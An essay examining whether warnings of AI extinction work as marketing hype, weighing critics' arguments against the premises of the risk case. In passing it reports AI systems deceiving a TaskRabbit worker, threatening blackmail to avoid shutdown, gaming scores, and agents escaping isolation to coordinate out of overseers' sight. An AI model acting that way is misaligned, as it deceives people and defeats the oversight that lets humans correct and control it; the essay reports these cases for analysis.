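# Do claims of existential risk from AI work as hype about what AI can do?

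## What is claimed, and what would have to be true

An existential-risk claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a public statement that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Scientists and philosophers have made such claims for well over a decade, and since 2023 the heads of the companies that build the most capable systems have made them too. Critics reply that these warnings work as hype because a machine that could end the world must be very powerful, so anyone who warns of it also promotes the product, intentionally or not. This is the hype argument, and it combines several claims that can be true or false separately.

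The latest round of this debate began in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. He had spent about three years there and at its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend) at Anthropic, publicly said that Coxon was correct, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

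Read as an alarm, the message is that two companies are racing towards something they may be unable to control and ought to slow down. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, also reads it as an advertisement in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic, both eyeing a trillion-dollar stock-market listing, need buyers to believe that they own the most powerful technology in history. A system that can wipe out civilisation, he jokes, "can surely handle some work emails". He considers the doomsday talk part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", so his argument could hold even if Coxon's assurance about marketing stunts is wholly true.

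### Existential risk, misuse and hype

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes existential risk as "spanning from loss of control to extinction". In a loss-of-control scenario, a system causes harm by pursuing goals nobody meant to give it, and nobody can stop it. This differs from misuse, where a person causes the harm, for example by breaking into computers or creating a pathogen with the help of a tool that works as designed.

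Public debate often does not separate the danger of people misusing AI from the danger of AI escaping human control. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has organised some of the best-known warnings, sorts AI risks into eight categories. According to Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), these include chemical weapons, personalised disinformation and minds that evolve beyond human control. Critics distinguish the two dangers more sharply. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* allows that AI could enable catastrophe through autonomous weapons or by making weapons easier to design, but holds that humans are the problem in both cases.

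The distinction matters because the two kinds of warning make different claims about capability. A warning that a finished model can find holes in banking software attributes a particular skill to a particular system, and someone with access can test it. Extinction warnings mostly concern systems that nobody has built, so the accuracy of a cyber warning doesn't settle whether the extinction claim is true. The two kinds can overlap, since a warning that a pathogen could kill everyone is an existential-risk claim whatever the cause, but most warnings about hacking and bioweapons describe far less harm.

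Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defines hype as "performance claims, capability narratives, or system descriptions" that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support. For Thais, empirical support means reproducible research whose results hold beyond the original experiment and are worded precisely. Under this definition, it is hype to write that a model understands language because it scored well on a multiple-choice test. Theoretical support means a provable derivation from statistics or mathematics.

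This definition depends on whether a claim is supported, so a claim can be hype when someone makes it and still come true later. It doesn't depend on intent, and Thais allows for accidental as well as deliberate hype. The definition fits forecasts less well. Nobody can derive either an AI takeover or a coming plateau from a theorem, so a strict reader would have to call nearly every statement about future AI hype, including the reassuring ones. A looser definition is more useful for judging warnings: hype is any statement about what a technology can do that goes beyond the evidence for it. For a forecast, that evidence can include trends and arguments, and people will disagree about how much weight to give them.

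### From the pause letter to 2026

Warnings of this kind were familiar by 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking issued one with the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell. The dispute over hype grew quickly after two texts appeared in the spring of 2023.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they refused, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter, which has gathered more than 31,000 signatures, asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and whether machines should spread propaganda and take over all the jobs. One of its premises was that existing systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", for which it cited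 OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. Thais cites the *Sparks* paper as an example of ungrounded claims about reasoning. The letter therefore repeated the companies' claims about their products as fact while asking them to stop training more powerful ones.

Executives of the major AI companies did not sign that letter, but they signed the next one. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement on 30 May, together with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk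 with pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no measures. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), gives the aim as making it easier to voice such concerns and to "open up discussion".

The hype argument was in print before the May statement. In March the Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant wrote that for a man in Altman's position, apocalyptic talk "serves your marketing strategy". After the statement, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to men shouting "hold me back!" and thought they were bluffing, though he granted that most of them meant well. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz wondered whether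 the campaign was connected to the executives' calls for regulation, since social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then gained a say in how lawmakers wrote them.

The argument came back in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model adept at finding software flaws, from general release. The Straits Times column *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* observed that the companies had moved from warning about existential risk to warning about lost jobs and cyberattacks, and called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports an interview in which Altman accused Anthropic, his competitor, of marketing through fear. Critics had said much the same of him three years earlier.

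Coxon's post then returned attention to extinction, and opposing essays followed within days, including a pair in Zeteo. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that the threat is real, and the Canadian critic Paris Marx answered him with *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026). The warnings have since grown more urgent. In *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), published by Mother Jones in November, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. That is an outlying view even among people who fear AI takeover.

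### Four claims in one argument

Writers who call existential-risk warnings hype may be making any of four claims. The effect claim is that hearing the warnings raises perceived capability, meaning what people believe AI systems can do. The overstatement claim is that the warnings convey more capability than the systems have. The benefit claim is that AI companies gain customers, capital or lenient rules from the warnings. The motive claim adds that companies issue the warnings in order to gain.

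The effect claim, that extinction warnings make people think AI is more capable, needs evidence. Someone who hears that a car's brakes may fail does not conclude that the car is fast. A reader of extinction warnings could similarly decide that AI is badly made, or that its makers are reckless, without thinking it more capable.

Two invented cases show that some of the claims can be true while others are false. In the first, a researcher sincerely warns that her company's next model could seize control of a national power grid. Newspaper readers conclude that the model must be brilliant, but tests later show that it cannot get into the grid at all. The effect and overstatement claims are true here, and the motive claim is false. In the second, the chief executive gives the same warning about a model that really could seize the grid, but he gives it only because he has grid security to sell.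 The motive claim is true, but so is what he tells the public. Altman mocked Anthropic by comparing it to someone who announces a bomb and offers a shelter for 100 million dollars. His comparison resembles the second case because the bomb in it is real.

Companies can also benefit from warning about AI without making it seem more capable. The Straits Times column points to research going back to the 1940s which found that speakers are more persuasive when they admit weaknesses. On that account, a company gains trust by talking about danger, whatever its audience thinks AI can do. Warnings meant as marketing can also fail. Kantrowitz, who voiced the suspicion about regulation in 2023, now writes in Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* that if the warnings are a marketing attempt, they are "a massive failure", because they invite hearings and pauses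 just when the companies need to grow.

For existential-risk claims to work as hype, the effect and overstatement claims must both be true. Warnings that change people's view of AI without overstating what it can do teach them something accurate about a powerful technology, while overstated warnings that change no one's view are only mistakes. The hype argument does not depend on motive, though motive matters for blame and for how far to trust the next warning from the same source. Several critics writing in 2026 have dropped the charge of bad motive. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning criticism that draws on hype and adds to it, but says he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. The TechCentral.ie writer also gives Coxon the benefit of the doubt, and objects only that doom claims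 tend to inflate what the companies claim.

Overstatement can take two forms. First, a speaker may overrate what AI will become. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reproduces a passage in which Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, says that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do anytime soon, though he calls Coxon's account of the laboratories disconcerting and plausible. Second, even if the speaker is careful about the future and makes no error, the audience may overrate the present by crediting today's chatbot with the powers of a machine that someone fears for 2030. Serazio's joke about the emails depends on this second mistake.

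### The distraction claim

Another charge, made alongside these and easily confused with them, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI does now. Baker made it in 2023 together with the charge of hype, naming exploited labour, stolen data and the consumption of resources. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Jack Stilgoe of University College London argues that regulators who build rules around "a future fantasy" give up on governing the technology that exists now. Sceptics in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) combine the charge with a version of the benefit claim, that doomsday talk could lead to rules that favour tech giants over small competitors.

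The distraction claim could be true even if every warning were accurate and none made anyone think better of an AI product. The Brookings commentary comes close to that position. It doesn't accuse anyone of marketing, and it accepts that the danger will eventually need to be addressed, but it argues that researchers and officials should spend most of their time on more urgent harms. Warnings could also be inflated without being a distraction, since they might draw attention to AI harms of every sort. Popular Science quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as saying that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and also reckless to ignore them.

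To test whether talk of extinction draws money and attention away from present harms, one would have to check whether funding, coverage or legislation for those harms falls when such talk rises. Thais reports that AI safety has attracted massive funding while organisations working on current harms get comparatively little, and argues that limited funds force a choice. The gap alone cannot show that one took money from the other, because donors who fear extinction might never have funded work on current harms.

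### What could test the four claims

A survey experiment is a good way to test the effect claim. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read either a warning or something else, then ask everyone to rate what AI can do. Any difference in ratings beyond what chance would produce is due to the text. A rise in sales after a famous warning cannot show that the warning caused it, because the products were improving and the companies were advertising at the same time.

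To judge whether a warning overstates what AI can do, one has to compare what people take from it with how the systems perform in tests. For forecasts, the nearest substitute is to check whether the intermediate steps have happened, and the evidence on those changes quickly. In July 2025 the Brookings commentary found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported after 11 weeks inside Anthropic that development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of the company's own models. But Mother Jones reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important data, and OpenAI, which published more detailed figures on a similar measure, found only a small increase. The support for a warning about self-improving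 AI therefore looks stronger or weaker depending a good deal on which of these reports one compares it with.

The evidence on the benefit claim is in sales, investment and the text of laws, but it is hard to know what would have happened without the warnings. Hundreds of billions of dollars have gone into AI since the pause letter, and some of that money may have come because of the fear and some despite it.

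Motive is the hardest to observe. The evidence for it includes what people say in private and whether they make sacrifices they would be unlikely to make if they didn't believe what they were saying. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he kept no stake in the company's valuation, though Kantrowitz notes that whistleblowing can make a career. But that is evidence about one employee, and the claim is about companies' motives. More relevant to companies is Coxon's statement, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them in private. If fear were chiefly a way to sell AI, we would expect them to play up their fears to the press instead, but so far this is one man's account of conversations that outsiders cannot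 check.

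## The argument that warnings of catastrophe advertise the product

Critics made this argument about other technologies before ChatGPT existed. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), a paper on AI products that do not work, explains his term as "criticism which both needs and feeds on hype".

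Vinsel's example is social media. The companies earn their money from advertisers, so they benefit from claiming that they can steer what users think and buy. Critics accepted that claim but presented it as sinister, as in the 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma*, which shows the companies all but controlling their users' minds. The critics' case relied on the claim, because they had much less to fear if it was false. They also made it more believable by repeating it as the companies' opponents, so an advertiser could watch the film and conclude that the adverts work.

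Some of the same people later turned to AI. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* describes a 2023 presentation by Tristan Harris, the film's central figure, and his colleague Aza Raskin. The presentation's sensational tone reminded Wired's Steven Levy of the film.

Criti-hype can also lead to bad rules. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that are claimed to do the impossible, discusses software sold as able to read emotions from faces. The US senator Jeff Merkley warned that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. A legislator who believed him might ban the software at protests but leave it unregulated in hiring and ordinary criminal investigations, where it would keep harming people. The makers would also have a senator's word that their product works. This example depends on the software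 not working, because if it could spot dissidents, Merkley's warning would be accurate and a ban at protests would be a sensible start.

Vinsel later widened his complaint, arguing in 2024 that critical researchers pick the latest hyped technology over the ones that already hurt people, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*. This is close to the distraction claim. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* introduced a podcast in which he discussed criti-hype and AI doom. The term "criti-hype" doesn't fit AI perfectly, because social media companies boasted and outsiders added the fear, whereas the heads of AI companies do both.

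### Bender, Hanna and Calo on AI

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, made the best-known version of this argument about AI. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, they argue that company labs claim in their reports to find intelligence in their own products, that people who fear AI cite those reports as evidence that powerful machines may go rogue, and that regulators then turn to imaginary scenarios. The pause letter of 2023 fits this account well, since it cited two company papers that Bender and Hanna call junk science. But it is only one letter, and people were warning of catastrophe before either paper was published.

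In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna begin with a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI kills everyone. Answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna consider the number a fantasy in mathematical notation. They call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of a supposedly world-ending technology while it does everyday damage, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit after a faulty face match. They say talk of doom helps AI's makers by making them look powerful, "if not godlike".

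They define hype as the aggrandisement of something that you must buy or invest in early or else miss out on. AI hype also links the product to a popular fantasy of sentient machines, whose dark side audiences know from *Frankenstein*, *The Matrix* and the murderous computer in *2001*. An executive who hints at catastrophe can therefore rely on listeners to imagine how it would happen.

Bender put the argument more briefly on KQED's podcast *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*. She said that people who expect AI to solve every problem and people who expect it to kill everyone both believe that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and differ only about how it ends. This is a fair description of many people in both camps, though some who fear extinction reject the word "inevitable" and campaign to stop development. But their agreement doesn't show that the shared belief is false. Hanna added that the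 two camps are often the same people, and gave the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario with an ending in which everyone dies. She said he works at OpenAI, but he had left in 2024, before the scenario appeared.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a gentler case in Undark after the extinction statement of May 2023. He knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were genuinely worried, but he still asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". One possible reason, he wrote, is that focusing on a distant threat costs a company less than fixing bias, surveillance or energy use today. Another is that "doomsaying is great marketing", because saying your work threatens human existence is a good way to persuade people that it matters.

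### Claims about AI's limits that are now out of date

These texts rest partly on claims about what AI cannot do, and some of those claims no longer hold. Bender and Hanna wrote in early 2024 that language models have no understanding of their text, "let alone the ability to reason". Test scores can't settle whether a model understands anything, which is partly a philosophical question. But Bender and Hanna also dismissed OpenAI's claim that its systems can solve problems absent from their training data, because outsiders couldn't check it without seeing the data. Outsiders have since tested this ability by writing new problems. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, the best model scored about 0.5 percent in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. It is therefore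 no longer correct to flatly deny that these systems can reason, in the sense of solving new problems.

Calo wrote in 2023 that he saw "no obvious path" from models that predict the next word to an AI that could form a hostile intent or evade every effort to contain it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board nobody had approved. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, which is far from hostile intent, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it found out. The case therefore weakens Calo's doubt about escape more than his doubt about hostile intent.

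Bender has not changed her view of the companies. After Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would withhold its Mythos model, she told the BBC that the alarm was "just part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Outsiders struggle to judge such a charge when a warning is issued. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and see early training data on later models months ahead. A warning that sounds inflated compared with public chatbots may therefore be a fair description of a model in testing. But a company could also exaggerate during those weeks, and nobody outside could contradict it.

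All this bears on the overstatement claim, not the effect claim. The critics give four accounts of how a warning might make AI seem more capable or benefit a company in some other way.

### The warning presupposes the power

Anyone who says that a product might end the world assumes that it is, or soon will be, powerful enough to do so. People who debate how to stop AI from killing everyone have also accepted that it could, and may never ask whether it is that powerful. Rushkoff's image of men shouting "hold me back!" works the same way. A man who begs his friends to restrain him implies to bystanders that he would win the fight, and he doesn't have to prove it as long as his friends hold on.

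The argument's second step is that making AI seem powerful helps sell it. Calo argued that while the long-term fear is that AI will destroy humanity, businesses and schools fear being left behind in the near term. He added that governments might likewise decide not to let China get there first. An interview in Tech Policy Press' *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?* also describes companies coming to believe that they will lose out if they don't adopt AI. Bender told KQED that managers who have accepted this idea then order their staff to find uses for the tools. Bender and Hanna note that venture capital firms put 27.1 billion dollars into AI and machine-learning companies in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of all they invested. That figure shows how much investors wanted AI, but not how much of that demand came from warnings of catastrophe.

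The hype argument assumes that listeners treat danger as a sign of competence. In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report which warns that its F-150 trucks may burst into flames. He uses the comparison to show how absurd the AI companies' conduct is, and calls that conduct "doom trolling". But the comparison also weakens the hype argument, because nobody would take Ford's report for an advertisement. A defender of the argument can reply that catching fire is no part of what a truck is for, whereas an AI company sells intelligence, which is what makes the imagined machine dangerous. That reply is plausible for a warning about a machine that outwits its makers, but weaker for a warning about a system that wrecks a power grid by mistake.

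For warnings to advertise a product, listeners must also attribute the power of a future machine to the product on sale now. Human-like descriptions of software may encourage them to do this. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that such descriptions help produce the misperceptions on which hype depends. If a company says that its chatbot thinks and that a later system may scheme, listeners can easily imagine the two as the same being at different stages of development.

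A survey experiment could count against the claim that extinction warnings make present AI seem more capable, or the claim that they help sell it. The first claim would be in doubt if readers of a warning did not rate present AI as more capable. If they did but became less willing to use or buy AI, the first claim would hold and the second would fail.

### The maker as the only competent guardian

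A company can also profit from fear by offering itself as the protection. It can argue that the danger is real but somebody will build the technology anyway, so careful people should build it first, and that the people who know enough to be careful are mostly those already working on it. By this argument, officials should let the careful company continue and listen to it when they write the rules. Newport's imaginary Ford report ends with the same excuse. The company regrets the fires but says it can do nothing while "less cautious" car makers exist.

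The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a version of this criticism in 2026, arguing that the story of dangerous AI helps large technology companies hold off regulators and gain more control over the technology's future. The piece opens with Anthropic's announcement that it would not release Mythos generally because of a large increase in the model's capabilities. The announcement reports a leap in power and also presents the company as responsible enough to hold it back. Altman had this mechanism in mind when he accused Anthropic of selling bomb shelters. But a company that had built a dangerous model and acted responsibly would have to say much the same thing, so a reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether the warning is sincere. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts cigarette companies, which sowed doubt about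 harms that scientists had found, with AI companies, which volunteer warnings of future harms.

This account could hold even if the warnings don't make AI seem more capable. A warning could sway a senator who already thinks AI is powerful and only wonders whom to put in charge, so the account supports the benefit claim more than the effect claim. But it requires the audience to trust the person who raised the alarm, and people don't always do so. Someone who hears a chief executive admit that his product may kill everybody could conclude that he, of all people, shouldn't build it, and might ask for an outside regulator or a ban.

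The account is weaker if people who hear executives' warnings trust the companies less, or if legislators who cite the warnings pass laws that the companies opposed and that cost them more than they cost smaller rivals. It is stronger if the warnings end in voluntary promises that the companies wrote themselves. Bender and Hanna think this has happened, and cite the commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless.

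### Enchanted determinism

A subtler argument is about what talk of superhuman machines hides. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) studied how researchers and journalists describe deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, in which networks of many layers find patterns in large amounts of data. They noticed that people call these systems magical and beyond present scientific understanding, yet also treat their outputs as accurate about the world, even about a person's character or identity. Campolo and Crawford call this combination enchanted determinism.

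The idea of enchantment in this argument comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who held that modern people believe they can in principle master everything by calculation, with no mysterious forces at work. Deep learning brings back a sense of mystery because experts cannot fully explain why it works as well as it does, even though it consists entirely of calculation.

One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A Wired reporter took its play as proof that machines were capable of "moments of genius". Campolo and Crawford describe it as pattern analysis and optimisation by a program trained on a massive set of past games. Another example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who used a neural network to guess sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. The system was right 81 percent of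 the time for men and 71 percent for women, compared with 61 and 54 percent for human judges. Wang and Kosinski suggested that faces hold more information about orientation than the human brain can interpret. Campolo and Crawford point out that the study included only white faces, allowed for only two genders, and used human judges hired through an online marketplace for small tasks. The accuracy figures drew attention away from these choices and from the lack of an explanation for what the network had picked up.

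If nobody can understand an AI system, its makers can also deflect responsibility for any harm by saying they could not have foreseen it. *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) says the makers get to claim that they have built something of great power over which they have no responsibility or control, a description that would also fit a loss-of-control warning. The paper adds that supposed critics repeat these grand claims, a pattern also known as criti-hype. In *Smoke & Mirrors*, Thomasen and Kellen (2025) go further and treat the appeal to magic as a strategy for avoiding legal and moral blame.

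Enchanted determinism supports the hype argument less directly than people who use the idea sometimes suggest. Campolo and Crawford wrote mostly about optimistic talk, three years before the extinction statement, so applying their idea to doom extends it. They also say that enchanted determinism is "not reducible to marketing hype", because it operates when systems succeed, at least by the measures their makers chose. M. C. Elish and danah boyd, whom they cite, make the simpler charge that magical talk lets businesses promise more than their methods can deliver. Only that charge involves overstatement, since a program can play Go exactly as well as advertised and still leave people with a mistaken idea of what sort of thing it is.

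Bender and Hanna also object to the term "AI". They argue that it covers photo-sharpening tools, welfare-eligibility software and chatbots, and that sharing a name makes each seem cleverer. People impressed by a chatbot may then accept a decision about benefits from a much cruder program. Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology stopped using the term in 2022 because it thought such terms mislead the public.

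The enchantment account holds only if hearing that nobody understands AI makes people more impressed by it. Campolo and Crawford quote Stuart Russell, one of the scientists who has warned about AI the longest, among others calling deep learning "a kind of magic". He was admitting ignorance, and went on to say that nobody knows why it works. It is an open question whether the public would be impressed, like the Wired reporter, or alarmed, like an engineer told the same thing about a bridge. Researchers could test this by telling some people that experts cannot explain a model, then asking how capable and how reliable they think it is. Lower ratings would count against the account, as would finding that a plain description of the engineering leaves people just as impressed as before.

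### Press coverage as free publicity

An executive who warns of extinction gets a claim about the company's product into the news without paying for an advert. The report usually includes the company's name and often the name of its chatbot. Readers may be less sceptical of a news report than of an advert, and reporters cannot easily check a forecast about a machine that doesn't exist. Other outlets then report the reaction, and critics repeat the warning to dispute it.

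Some evidence suggests that journalists pass on the industry's view of itself. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* cites a study by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, which found that more than half of British articles on AI focused on new industry products and that 12 percent mentioned Elon Musk. Commentators rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem. But the study dates from 2018 and counts stories about products, so it provides little evidence of how newspapers handle warnings. Conflict makes a better story about a warning, which gives editors good reason to quote critics. Popular Science, for example, gave much of its report on the 2023 statement to people who thought it was hype.

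Publicity from extinction warnings helps AI companies only if readers remember how powerful the technology is said to be and forget the criticism of the companies building it. A chemical company gets plenty of free coverage after a leak, but would rather not have it. Coverage of extinction warnings would be just as unwelcome if it mostly led readers to avoid the companies' products or support restrictions on them. A count of articles cannot settle this, because it doesn't measure what readers concluded from them.

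### Critics who allege intent and critics who allege only an effect

Some of these writers accuse the companies of deliberately using warnings of catastrophe as advertising. Altman described the arrival of superintelligence as perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history, and Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* calls this OpenAI's marketing strategy: "The paranoia is the marketing." Thomasen and Kellen's word "strategically" and Rushkoff's image of a bluffing fighter also imply a purpose, although Rushkoff granted that most of the signatories meant well.

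Vinsel's idea doesn't require bad faith. The critics in his social media example were trying to hurt the companies and helped them by accident. Campolo and Crawford didn't need to attribute magical language to people selling a product either, because they found it among experts, critics and the wider public. Calo's position is in between, since he thinks the signatories' fear is sincere but that market forces also helped produce the statement.

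Bender and Hanna make both charges. They use the words "con" and "ruse", which imply deliberate deceit, and their book calls Altman an adman. Yet the same chapter says that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, and that "what really matters is that they can sell it that way". Proof that an executive is sincere would answer the charge of deceit, but to rebut the rest of their case, a defender would have to show that the executive's fear does not help sell the product.

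Even the critics' own writing contains hints that the warnings are sincere. Techdirt quotes Altman's list of the supplies he had stockpiled for a catastrophe, including guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks. He made the remark in 2016, before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell. Rushkoff (2025), in *Is AI the next Dumbwaiter?*, recalls a conversation at a private retreat for technology executives before the current boom. The co-founder of a social media app took him aside, worried that Rushkoff's writing could get him into trouble with the AIs. Rushkoff at first assumed that he meant trouble with the technology executives.

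## The reply that the risk argument rests on separate premises

An executive who stockpiles guns and gas masks may well mean what he says, but sincere people can be wrong. Many defenders of the warnings therefore set motive aside and argue about the reasons for expecting a catastrophe. Those reasons fit into four premises, none of which mentions a company:

1. Future AI systems may exceed humans at most tasks.
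2. The goals of those systems may differ from what people want.
3. With almost any goal, a capable system does better if it has more resources and stays switched on.
4. People may fail to keep such a system under control.

Anyone who accepts all four premises has reason to think AI could permanently take control away from people, or kill them. Only the first premise predicts how capable AI will become. The second and third are about what a capable system would aim at, and the fourth is about whether people could stop it. None of the premises is about a product now on sale.

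The second premise doesn't require a machine with a will of its own. The 2025 Brookings commentary, which casts doubt on the idea that the danger is near, explains that AI systems are tools that do what people tell them to do, and people can give them the wrong instructions. In one case, developers trained a program to collect points in a racing game, expecting it to win the race, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points.

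Philosophers call the third premise instrumental convergence, because very different final goals converge on the same intermediate ones. The standard example comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title refers to machines far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. He imagines such a machine with the goal of making paper clips. Even without hating people, it would take their materials to make more paper clips and resist their attempts to stop it, because it can't make any when it's off.

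Most of the premises are worded with "may", so the argument establishes a possibility, and people can accept it while disagreeing enormously about the odds. Someone who gives each of the four premises an even chance of being true if the earlier ones are should put the probability of all four at about 6 percent. Someone who gives each premise one chance in ten should put it at one in 10,000. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. By that standard even one in 10,000 is far too high, though it is odd to compare a rate per flight with the probability of a single event.

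### The forecast that the argument shares with hype

The argument doesn't depend on what companies now say about their products. Someone who thinks today's chatbots are all useless could still accept all four premises about machines built in 2060. The Brookings commentary comes close to this position. In July 2025 it said that progress had slowed and that human-level general intelligence was remote, but it still called building such systems extremely risky until researchers get better at giving them the right goals. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 jumped in 2026, which undermined the commentary's claims about progress but doesn't affect what it says about goals.

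Critics can reply that the first premise, that AI will become very capable, is also what AI companies most want investors to believe. Anyone who defends the risk argument eventually has to defend that forecast, and listeners can accept it without accepting the other premises. A fund manager might hear all four premises, dismiss the last three as philosophy, and buy shares because of the first.

The evidence people offer for the premises also depends more on the companies than the premises themselves do. The pause letter relied on company papers to show that machines were catching up with humans. The Brookings commentary illustrates goals going wrong with a test in which GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites. GPT-4 pretended to be a person with poor eyesight and tricked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit into helping. The commentary also mentions an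 Anthropic model that threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down before it had finished its tasks. People tell such stories to show that AI systems can be unsafe, but they also make current products sound cunning.

Defenders can answer that stating the first premise is not hype if the evidence supports it, no matter who profits. An oil company and a climate scientist may both predict that the world will burn more oil, but the scientist isn't trying to sell it. The comparison is imperfect. People might buy AI because a forecast of superintelligence impressed them, whereas nobody buys petrol because of a forecast of global warming. Whether people do buy AI for that reason is a question about the effect claim, and analysing the premises can't answer it.

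### The argument before the industry

The main ideas behind the risk argument are much older than the AI companies that some critics suspect of making the danger up. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) told listeners to a BBC radio discussion programme that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers. He expected them to take control at some stage, as Samuel Butler had imagined in his Victorian novel *Erewhon*.

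Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, set out more of the modern argument. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He rejected the comfortable idea that a machine can only do what its makers put into it. His evidence was that draughts programs could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that machines can go beyond their designers' limits and may then be "both effective and dangerous".

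Wiener feared a loss of control mainly because machines work so fast that one may finish its work before anyone understands what it is doing. He compared the people in charge to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they get no signals about where their limbs are. Similarly, an off switch is useless to people who don't learn in time that they need it.

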